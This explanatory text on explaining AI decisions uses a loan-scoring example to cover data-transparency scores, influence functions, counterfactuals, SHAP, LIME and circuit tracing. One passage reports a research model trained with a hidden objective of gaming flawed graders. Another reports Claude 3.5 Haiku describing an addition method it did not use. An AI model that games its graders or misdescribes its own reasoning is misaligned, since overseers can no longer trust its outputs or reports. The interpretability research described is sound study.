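The Stanford-led group scores leading developers with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers, and training data was among the weakest areas. The average score was 31% for how companies acquire their data and 15% for the data's properties, which cover its size, languages and subject areas, whether an outsider has access, and whether anyone could recreate it.

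| Developer | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

Companies that release their models' weights are not necessarily open about their training data, as the transparency scores of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek show. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell how much of a high test score comes from memorization.

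Wan and colleagues collected this information before the EU could impose fines, and some companies have published more since. The index measures disclosure, not the quality of the data, so IBM's perfect score doesn't mean its data is unbiased. The score does show that a large company can disclose this much and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other companies and may have less to lose from disclosure than a developer whose main product is a popular chatbot.

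### Tracing a score to past customers

Even with complete access to the data, the applicant would not know which past customers led to the score of 5. The direct way to find out is to remove each customer in turn, retrain the network each time and see how the score changes. With 5,000 customers, this would take 5,000 rounds of training.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from older statistics to neural networks in 2017. If s is the applicant's score, the estimate for removing one training example is:

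change in s ≈ (1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇L

- n is the number of training examples.
- ∇L measures how the network's error on the removed example responds to a small change in each weight, and so how hard the example was pulling on that weight.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the average error over all the examples curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimate smaller where the other examples hold a weight firmly in place.
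- ∇s measures how the applicant's score responds to each weight.

A training example has a large influence on the decision about this applicant if it strongly affected weights that the other examples constrained only weakly and that matter for the decision.

This is easy to check in the small network if only its last weight, the −1 in front of h2, can change. Suppose the target score for customers who defaulted is 0, and the error is half the square of the difference between score and target. One defaulter had an income of 37.5, a debt of 15 and one missed payment, which gives an h2 of 10 and a score of 5. The score was 5 too high, so ∇L is 5 × 10 = 50. The applicant's h2 is 7, so ∇s is 7. If the squares of h2 add up to 1,000 over all the examples, n × H is 1,000. Removing this defaulter should then raise the applicant's score by about 7 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.35. Retraining without the defaulter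 would raise it by 7 × 50 / 900 ≈ 0.39, because the removal also takes 100 off the sum of squares.

Most of the computation comes from H, which has one row and one column for every weight. For the loan network, with seven weights, H contains 49 numbers. For the larger version of Nubank's nuFormer, it contains about 10^17, far too many to calculate and invert, so researchers have to approximate. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) did this for language models with up to 52 billion weights. They still needed a separate calculation for each training text they considered, so they could search only part of the data.

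The estimates can also be badly wrong. The formula assumes that training found the best possible weights and that removing an example shifts them only slightly, which often isn't true of deep networks. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often erroneous for deeper ones. Juhan Bae and colleagues (2022) found that influence functions often match retraining poorly in deep networks, but come closer to predicting the effect of continuing training from the present weights without the example. An auditor can test an estimate by removing the few customers with the largest estimated influence and retraining several times, since two runs on identical data can give different scores.

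Even an accurate estimate may not satisfy the applicant. The defaulter in the example accounts for about a third of a point, and in a realistic dataset each customer would account for far less. The method is more useful to the lender, which can check the most influential records for mistakes.

For language models, users can also search the training data for text that matches the model's output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models. It finds long, unusual stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of word fragments and takes seconds. It is possible only because the institute publishes its training data.

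A match in OLMoTrace shows that the text was in the model's training data, but not that it caused the answer. If OLMo writes that "a missed payment stays on your file for six years", OLMoTrace might find the sentence on one bank's website. But the model could have learned the fact from many other pages that word it differently, so deleting the bank's page from the training data might not change the answer. The absence of a match also proves little, because the model may be paraphrasing. OLMoTrace is therefore better suited to checking whether an answer copies someone's text or repeats a dubious source than to explaining why the model gave that answer.

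### Reasons to withhold the data

Privacy is the strongest reason for a lender not to publish its training data. Deleting the names would not be enough to protect people. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that the places and days of four purchases could single out 90% of them. The raw transactions used to train nuFormer are the same kind of data. But privacy is no reason to keep people from seeing their own records. When researchers at two Californian universities requested theirs from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, none of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

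Copyright is a reason to keep the text of the works secret, but not their titles. A developer allowed to copy a novel for training may still have no right to put the full text online, and the novelist would not want it to. The novelist would benefit from a list of titles or a search tool, but developers resist providing these. Wan and colleagues point out that lawsuits discourage disclosure, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that an OpenAI representative told Californian lawmakers they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the data. A company's wish to avoid being sued is not a reason for the public to accept secrecy, because the lawsuit may be justified.

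Competition is a better reason to withhold exact proportions and cleaning methods than to withhold the names of sources. Developers spend heavily to find which mixture of data works best, and a rival could copy a disclosed mixture for free. The Commission accepted this and doesn't ask for the mixture. Learning only that a competitor used Common Crawl, which anyone can download, is much less useful to a rival.

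Giving vetted researchers access to the data would meet most of these objections. National statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse tax and health records in secure rooms, where staff check that results don't identify anyone before releasing them. A lender could do the same with its 5,000 loans. Researchers could compare default rates between groups, look for the branch with the blanks and count the refused applicants, without publishing a single record. A language model developer could also let researchers search its training data on behalf of authors. To stop the lender from cleaning up its data before researchers see it, an auditor could ask it to publish a commitment to the data when it trains the network, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for rules.

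A regulator or university should choose the researchers, since applicants have little reason to trust people the lender picked and paid. The agreement should let the researchers publish unwelcome findings as long as these don't expose anyone's data.

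## Explaining one decision from the model's inputs and outputs

Researchers with access to the lender's loan records could find out why its network takes up to 10 points off for a missed payment, but the applicant would still not know which of their own figures led to the score of 5. The lender can investigate this by running the network again on changed figures and comparing the scores, without looking inside the network. It can report the results as a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change, or as a feature attribution, which assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the output. Both depend on choices that the applicant usually doesn't see.

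### Counterfactual explanations

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan with €1,000 less debt, with €2,500 more income, or without the missed payment. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but someone still has to choose which of these changes to mention. An applicant who hears only about the debt may overlook an error in the payment record. Mentioning only the missed payment doesn't help the applicant either if the record is correct, because they can't change it.

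A clerk can find these changes by trial and error because there are only three inputs. For larger networks, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed an automatic search for the changed figures x′ that solve this problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x stands for the applicant's actual figures, and f(x′) is the network's score for the changed ones.
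- y′ is the score to reach, in this case 10.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and the changed figures.
- λ sets how much it matters to reach the target, compared with staying close to the actual figures.

The search adjusts the inputs and leaves the weights alone, the reverse of training. It finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to 10. Since it can get stuck on a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. The different results can also give the applicant a choice.

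The answer depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results. Suppose this deviation is €8,000 for income and €4,000 for debt. Then €1,000 less debt is a distance of 0.25 and €2,500 more income is 0.31, so the search selects the debt reduction. At a bank where the deviations are €10,000 for income and €3,000 for debt, the same debt reduction is a distance of 0.33 and the same income increase is 0.25, so the search selects the income increase for an applicant with the same figures. If most customers have no missed payments, the deviation for that input is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so someone has to pick a scale by hand.

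A poorly chosen distance can produce impossible changes. If the lender measures distance by adding up the squared changes, the closest solution for the applicant is €78 more income, €194 less debt and 0.39 fewer missed payments. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, using squared changes gave an impossible grade average of 8.4. With their preferred distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

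The search also produced fractional values for race until the researchers restricted it to the two values in the data. After that, the explanations for both black students in the example changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network used race in scoring them. The explanations for the white students left race unchanged, although the same network had scored them. An input can therefore affect a decision even if the counterfactual explanation doesn't mention it.

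### Shapley values and the choice of a reference

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In feature attribution, the participants are the model's inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score.

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with Anna, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no missed payments. Anna scores 40, so there is a difference of 35 points to explain. The lender could replace Anna's figures with the applicant's one at a time and note how the score changes, but the size of each change depends on the order. Adding the missed payment lowers the score by 5 points if the debt is still 10, and by 7 points if it is already 12. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders.

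To calculate it, the lender needs the score for every combination of figures. The table includes a second reference, Ben, who has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, and also scores 40.

| Figures taken from the applicant | Score with the rest from Anna | Score with the rest from Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Income | 20 | 40 |
| Debt | 32 | 12 |
| Missed payments | 35 | 40 |
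| Income and debt | 12 | 12 |
| Income and missed payments | 15 | 40 |
| Debt and missed payments | 25 | 5 |
| All three | 5 | 5 |

The formula for the share φ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, n is the total number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this proportion is 1/3 if S is empty or has two members, and 1/6 if it has one. With Anna as the reference, the share assigned to missed payments is 1/3 × (35 − 40) + 1/6 × (15 − 20) + 1/6 × (25 − 32) + 1/3 × (5 − 12) = −6.

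| Reference | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (40, 10, 0) | −20 | −9 | −6 | −35 |
| Ben (30, 5, 0) | 0 | −31.5 | −3.5 | −35 |

Income is the main reason for the low score if the lender compares the applicant with Anna, and debt is the main reason if it compares them with Ben. Both calculations are correct. Income gets no share in the comparison with Ben because he earns the same as the applicant, but earning €2,500 more would have got the applicant approved. The missed payment gets a small share in both comparisons, though removing it would also have reversed the decision.

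Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used SHAP method on Shapley values. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three desirable properties. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes them, the shares plus the reference score must add up to the model's output, and an input that is the same as in the reference must get zero. An input's share also can't fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. But the proof takes v as given, so it doesn't settle whether the lender should use Anna or Ben.

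SHAP normally uses a sample of past customers as references and averages over them. This can create people who don't exist, for example by combining a low earner's income with a millionaire's debt, and the explanation then depends partly on how the network scores them. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally defined v differently, as the model's expected output for people who share the known inputs. This keeps the combinations realistic but can give a large share to an input that the network doesn't use, if that input is correlated with one that it does. A lender could then tell applicants that their age counted against them when the network doesn't take age as an input. The version with unrealistic people is therefore usually better for explaining what the network did.

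### LIME and the choice of a neighbourhood

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a decision with a simple model that imitates the complicated one only for similar cases. It works in four steps:

1. Create many variations on the applicant's figures.
2. Run the network on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the variations that are closer to the applicant.
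4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's scores.

More exactly, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + complexity(g)

where the sum runs over the variations z, w(z) is the weight of each, f is the network, and the last term penalises formulas that use many inputs or large coefficients. The finished formula is a *local surrogate*, and its coefficients serve as the attributions.

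The surrogate depends on how widely the lender varies the inputs. Suppose the lender varies only the applicant's income and weights all variations equally. Incomes of 29, 30 and 31 give scores of 3, 5 and 7, so each additional €1,000 adds 2 points, and the applicant correctly learns that €2,500 more would be enough. With incomes of 20, 30 and 40, the scores are −7, 5 and 25. The best-fitting straight line rises by only 1.6 points per €1,000, but it puts the applicant's present score at 7.7 instead of 5. An applicant who relied on this line would expect €1,500 more income to be enough, but the network would give them an 8 and refuse them again.

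Wachter and colleagues describe this as a three-way trade-off between how accurate a surrogate is, how easy it is to understand and how wide a range of cases it is valid for. Improving one usually makes another worse. The mismatch between 7.7 and 5 is a warning sign that the lender could easily check for and disclose. The lender shouldn't base advice to an applicant on a surrogate that gets that applicant's own score wrong.

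### Different reasons from one run to the next

SHAP's results also vary with the sample of customers it uses. Suppose the lender's past customers were a mixture of people like Ben and people like Anna. If a sample of 100 customers contains 75 people like Anna, income gets a share of −15.0 and debt −14.6. If it contains 70, income gets −14.0 and debt −15.8. The main reason changes from income to debt, even though the network, the applicant and the score are the same.

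Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens on real data. They explained each prediction five times, each with a new sample of 100 reference cases. For a transformer network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the most important input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A more sophisticated way of choosing the sample lowered this to 32.0%. Results were far more stable on two small datasets, one on German loans and one on diabetes, where the most important input stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations varied even for cases the network scored as almost certain.

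A lender could remove the variation by always using the same sample, but the explanation would still depend on which sample it used. Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with 100 representative cases, each standing for a cluster of similar people. The runs then agreed much more with each other but often disagreed with an explanation based on the full training data. For a decision tree trained on the borrower data, 89% of the explanations had top three inputs that clearly differed from those in the full-data version, compared with 6% for random samples.

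It is better to repeat the calculation and report which reasons stay the same. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions once each, or about 10 seconds per prediction. At that speed, a lender can repeat the calculation several times for every applicant it refuses.

Repetition doesn't help if two inputs carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the lender adds monthly repayments as an input alongside total debt. Training may produce one network that relies mostly on repayments and another, equally good, that relies mostly on debt. A faithful ranking describes each network correctly, so it must put a different input first for each. A stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete one can't leave the two inputs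 tied. The lender could give up completeness and report that "debt or repayments" lowered the score. If it only wants to explain the network it has installed, it can give up stability instead, but applicants may then get a different main reason whenever it retrains.

### Testing attributions against known answers

Repeated runs can give the same misleading answer. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is always 1. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no. When both are yes, only a change in A can change the output, so A seems to deserve all the credit, but A gets a SHAP score of 0 and B gets 0.25.

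This happens because SHAP compares the output with the average over all four combinations, which is 0.75. Fixing A first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Fixing B first raises it to 1.25, and fixing A then lowers it to 1. A's two effects, +0.25 and −0.25, cancel out. B does affect the average as long as A is unknown, but someone who received this decision knows the value of A, and SHAP's scores would lead them to change the wrong input. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores based on which inputs, once fixed, guarantee the output.

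Attribution errors are harder to measure on realistic data, because nobody knows the correct attributions. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested LIME and SHAP on synthetic datasets in which only five or six of 20 inputs affected the answer. When the answer depended on a weighted sum of the inputs, 91.5% of LIME's top inputs and 80.1% of SHAP's were among those that mattered. When it depended on products of inputs, the figures fell to 36.7% for LIME and 47.8% for SHAP, while choosing at random would have given 30%. However, Katakam compared the explanations with the formula behind the data, not with what the networks had learned. The networks for the harder tasks fitted their training examples perfectly but got about 15% of new cases wrong, so they may have relied on some of the irrelevant inputs. If so, an explanation that named those inputs would have been faithful to the network.

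On two real datasets, Katakam instead blanked out the inputs that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell by almost the same amount for LIME, SHAP and the other methods. But this test uses rankings averaged over many people, and methods that agree on average can still disagree about one applicant. For the loan applicant, a missed payment has the largest gradient (−10), while SHAP ranks either income or debt first, depending on the reference. Someone could therefore present any of the three inputs as the main reason.

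Another test is to damage the network and see whether the explanation changes. Attribution methods for image classifiers usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affected the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, turned out not to depend on the weights.

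*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network may produce a map that traces the object. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. A failure is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it may be due to the data, and a pass doesn't prove that the map is right.

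The lender can try a version of this test on the second loan network, whose last weight is −0.2 instead of −1. With Anna as the baseline, the share assigned to missed payments shrinks from −6 to −1.2, as it should when the network gives them less weight. If an explanation tool gave the same shares for both networks, the lender should stop using that tool.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

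Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that someone who sees only the attributions may be unable to predict how the model would respond to a change. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The attributions are *complete*, meaning that they add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference score. They are also *linear*, which means that if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, an input's share depends only on its own function.
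- The input in question can vary continuously around the case, and at least some reference cases lie outside the range of interest.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and differently further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

SHAP and integrated gradients both meet the first condition. Integrated gradients moves from the reference to the case in small steps and adds up the effect of each input along the way. Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing. For example, if a rule always detects when a model's score rises with income, it must also wrongly report a rise for some models whose score falls.

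A network whose only input is income shows why. Suppose it gives a score of 5 for an income of 30 and 25 for the reference income of 50. The shares must add up to the difference, so income gets −20, whether the score rises steadily between 30 and 50 or first drops to 0 at an income of 35 and then climbs. An applicant who raised their income from 30 to 35 would get a higher score from the first network and a lower score from the second, but the explanation is the same for both.

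The theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a network could represent, and explanation methods may do better on a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested the methods on real networks, using eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. They measured how well each method's explanations could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME often did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images.

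These experiments used a rather naive rule for interpreting attributions, treating a positive share as a sign that raising the input would raise the score. By that rule, the applicant's −20 for income would mean that earning less would raise their score, but it actually reflects an income below Anna's. Someone who took the reference into account might have done better. The theorem is harder to dispute on these grounds, because it covers every way of interpreting the shares for a given case and reference.

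However, all the usual methods show exactly how a linear model responds, and gradients are reliable for any model if the change is small enough. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check ten inputs for an effect with over 90% reliability. If the applicant only wants to know whether €2,500 more income would be enough, the lender needs to run the network only once, with the higher income.

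People can also manipulate such explanations, as Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out.

### Defences, and cards that state what a reader may conclude

Defenders of these methods can point out that many of the failures come from using an explanation for the wrong purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME partly to help people decide whether to trust a model. In their experiments, non-experts used it to choose which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and to improve a bad one by removing misleading words from its inputs. Attributions can serve these purposes if they are roughly right over many cases, whereas advice to one applicant has to be right for that applicant.

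Depending on a reference is also less of a defect if the lender discloses the reference. People often explain things by comparison, and "your debt is the main difference between you and approved customers who earn the same" is a clear statement that someone could check. The explanation becomes misleading when the lender leaves out the comparison and says only that debt was the main reason.

Anyone who can run the network can confirm a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats inputs as independent. They defend this partly by arguing that people can use the explanations to look for errors in their data, and a clerical error in one figure usually leaves the others unchanged. This defence is weaker when the applicant wants to know what to do next.

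A counterfactual explanation describes the model's output at a single point, but people naturally draw wider conclusions that it doesn't support. Someone who hears that €14,000 in savings would have been enough will assume that €20,000 would be enough too, that the advice will still hold in two years, and perhaps that it applies to similar people. Günther and colleagues, who proposed explanation cards, start from these conclusions. They prove that the explanation provides no reliable information about how the model behaves unless the advice holds in some region around the applicant or around the suggested figures, so the card has to describe that region.

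For the loan applicant, the advice to repay €1,000 leaves no margin, because the score would be exactly 10 and any fall in income would bring it below the cut-off. A card could offer safer advice:

> We refused your application because it scored 5, and we approve scores of 10 or more. If you reduce your debt from €12,000 to €10,000, you will score 15. Reducing it further will not lower your score. We would still approve the loan if your income fell, as long as it stayed at €27,500 or more. If you miss another payment, this advice no longer applies, and we would refuse the loan even at a debt of €10,000. This advice also applies only to the scoring system we use today.

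Cards for SHAP are more technical. An input's SHAP value may not show how the prediction would change if that input changed, because changing one input can also change the shares of the others. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who sees that age has a negative share in a 43-year-old's heart disease prediction and a share of zero in a 53-year-old's. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the 43-year-old were older, but in one of their examples the prediction fell with age. For their card, they take the 50 most similar patients, vary only the age of each, and plot the range of resulting changes in the prediction next to the SHAP values. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to draw conclusions about age from the SHAP values.

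The cards make explanations more honest, but not always useful. The region in which the advice holds may be so small that no applicant could stay inside it, and it may be hard to find. The loan card in the paper describes a decision tree, whose regions anyone can read off its branches. Finding a region for a network with hundreds of inputs takes a long search that may miss exceptions. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

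### Choosing and checking a method

The lender could proceed as follows:

1. **Settle the question.** A counterfactual explanation suits an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision. Shapley values suit someone who wants to know what separates this applicant from a particular group. Gradients or a local surrogate suit an engineer who wants to know how the score responds to small changes.
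2. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the distance, reference group or neighbourhood before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the one that produces the most convenient reason. Include these choices in the explanation.
3. **Calculate exactly where possible.** Three inputs need only eight scores. With hundreds of inputs, repeat the calculation with several larger samples and report only the reasons that stay the same.
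4. **Run the network on the result.** If the explanation implies that less debt would help, reduce the debt and look at the score. Then try slightly different figures to see how far the advice holds.
5. **Try a different network.** Repeat the explanation on a network with altered weights. If the decisions change but the explanation doesn't, discard the method.
6. **Give more than one counterfactual explanation.** Include at least one change that the applicant could make, and one for each record that might be wrong and would have reversed the decision.

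The applicant can't do these checks without access to the network. But they can ask the lender which reference it used and request a new score with one figure changed, which requires the lender to run the network only once.

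## Explaining one decision from inside the network or in the model's own words

Rerunning the loan network with changed figures shows that the missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 7 points, but not how the network arrived at the lower score. To find the steps in between, researchers can examine the network's intermediate results and try to work out what each one stands for. If the model is a language model, they can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A lender that used a language model to read bank statements and recommend decisions could try both.

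### Finding concepts inside a network

Researchers often call a hidden unit a neuron, and its value for a particular case its activation. The simplest way to interpret a neuron is to collect the cases where its activation is highest and see what they have in common. For h2, the second hidden unit of the loan network, these cases would be people with large debts and several missed payments, so "warning level" is a reasonable label.

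This doesn't work if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose a larger network has two neurons, A = 2M + J and B = M + 2J, where M is the number of missed payments and J the number of recent job changes. Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but 2A − B equals 3M, and 2B − A equals 3J. An applicant with one missed payment and two job changes has A = 4 and B = 5, so 2A − B = 3, which gives M = 1. Researchers call such a combination of neurons a *direction*. In principle, a network can use directions to represent more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a few of the concepts occur in the same case. This idea is called *superposition*.

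Nobody knows in advance which directions a large network uses. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, searched for them by training a second network to reproduce the output of a language model's neurons from a much larger set of units, called features. Training minimises

Σ |ŷ − y|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is the output of the original neurons in one layer, ŷ is the reconstruction, and the sum runs over all layers. The number λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features at once. For Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features. Only about a hundred are typically active at any one word or word fragment. The researchers then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

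A sensible label doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. Similar tools also produce meaningful-looking features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The saliency maps that stayed the same after researchers randomised the weights have the same problem. To show that a feature matters, researchers have to trace its effects and then change it.

### Tracing and testing the steps

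The strength of a link between two features is the activation of the first multiplied by the weight that connects it to the second. For the loan applicant, the links are easy to calculate:

- Income adds 30 to h1 and debt takes off 24, which leaves 6.
- Debt adds 12 to h2, the missed payment adds 10 and a constant takes off 15, which leaves 7.
- h1 adds 6 × 2 = 12 to the score and h2 takes off 7, which leaves 5.

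Ameisen and colleagues call a diagram of such links an attribution graph. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP divide the score only among the inputs, whereas an attribution graph also includes the intermediate steps.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

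Researchers test such a graph by changing a step and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a missed payment lowers the applicant's score through h2, setting h2 to zero should raise the score to 12, and it does. They can also copy in a value from another case. Someone with a debt of 10 and one missed payment has an h2 of 5, and with that value the applicant would score 7. Lindsey and colleagues likewise replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from a sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

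Lindsey and colleagues also traced an answer that was closer to a real decision. They described to the model a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question hadn't mentioned. Pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. A doctor could follow and criticise this account, but it came from a textbook case. In a more complicated case, the researchers found many rules of thumb operating in parallel.

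An intervention can also show how much of the behaviour a graph has missed. The study included a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores from the flawed programs that grade language models during training. It often added an unrequested rhyme to its poems because documents in its training data had said that the graders rewarded this. Suppressing the features that represented what the graders reward lowered the probability that the model would start such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%, so something other than those features must account for the remaining 12%.

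Some of these tests are weaker than they look. In the method that Lindsey and colleagues used, the test's design guarantees that certain effects on other features will agree with the graph. The researchers therefore regard the effect on the model's final answer as the most important evidence.

### How a model added 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two main routes in the graph:

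1. One route estimated the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other route found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Asked how it had got this result, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same two routes as before.

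The researchers also tested the last-digit route on an academic reference, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the model again needed 36 + 59. When they replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, but learning to add through adjustments to its weights, without any such description. The same mismatch could occur when a language model recommends refusing a loan. A model trained on many letters that attribute refusals to debt or missed payments can write a convincing one whatever led to its recommendation.

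The school method gives the right answer here, so a reader who checked the sum would find nothing wrong with the explanation. The example doesn't show how often models misdescribe their own calculations, since it concerns one sum and one small model.

### What the tracing left out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model did.

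One reason is that the graphs describe a substitute for the model. In a smaller language model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features throughout. After they removed the easy prompts, the substitute's most likely next word fragment matched the original's on 50% of the rest. To trace a particular answer, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. Two systems with the same output can also reach it by different steps.

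The graphs also don't show how a transformer selects which earlier words to use, a process called attention. The researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model and treat it as given. If a language model refused a loan because of one line in a bank statement, the graph might show how that line led to the refusal, but not why the model selected that line from hundreds of others.

The full graphs are too large to read. Ameisen and colleagues usually remove about nine-tenths of the points (features and whatever else the links connect), which loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. What remains often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links. Researchers then group related features by hand, so two people could summarise the same decision differently. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the resulting diagrams are subjective simplifications.

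Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, whereas a year of bank statements contains thousands of words.

### Whether neurons are readable after all

Researchers trained these substitutes because they believed individual neurons were too muddled to interpret. A well-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats and cars. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread such cases. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the example, the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

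Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and grew into neighbouring ones. For instance, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

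In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a model's steps through its own neurons takes about as few units as tracing them through specially trained features. A lender that could trace the neurons directly would not have to train a substitute or worry about how closely it matches the original.

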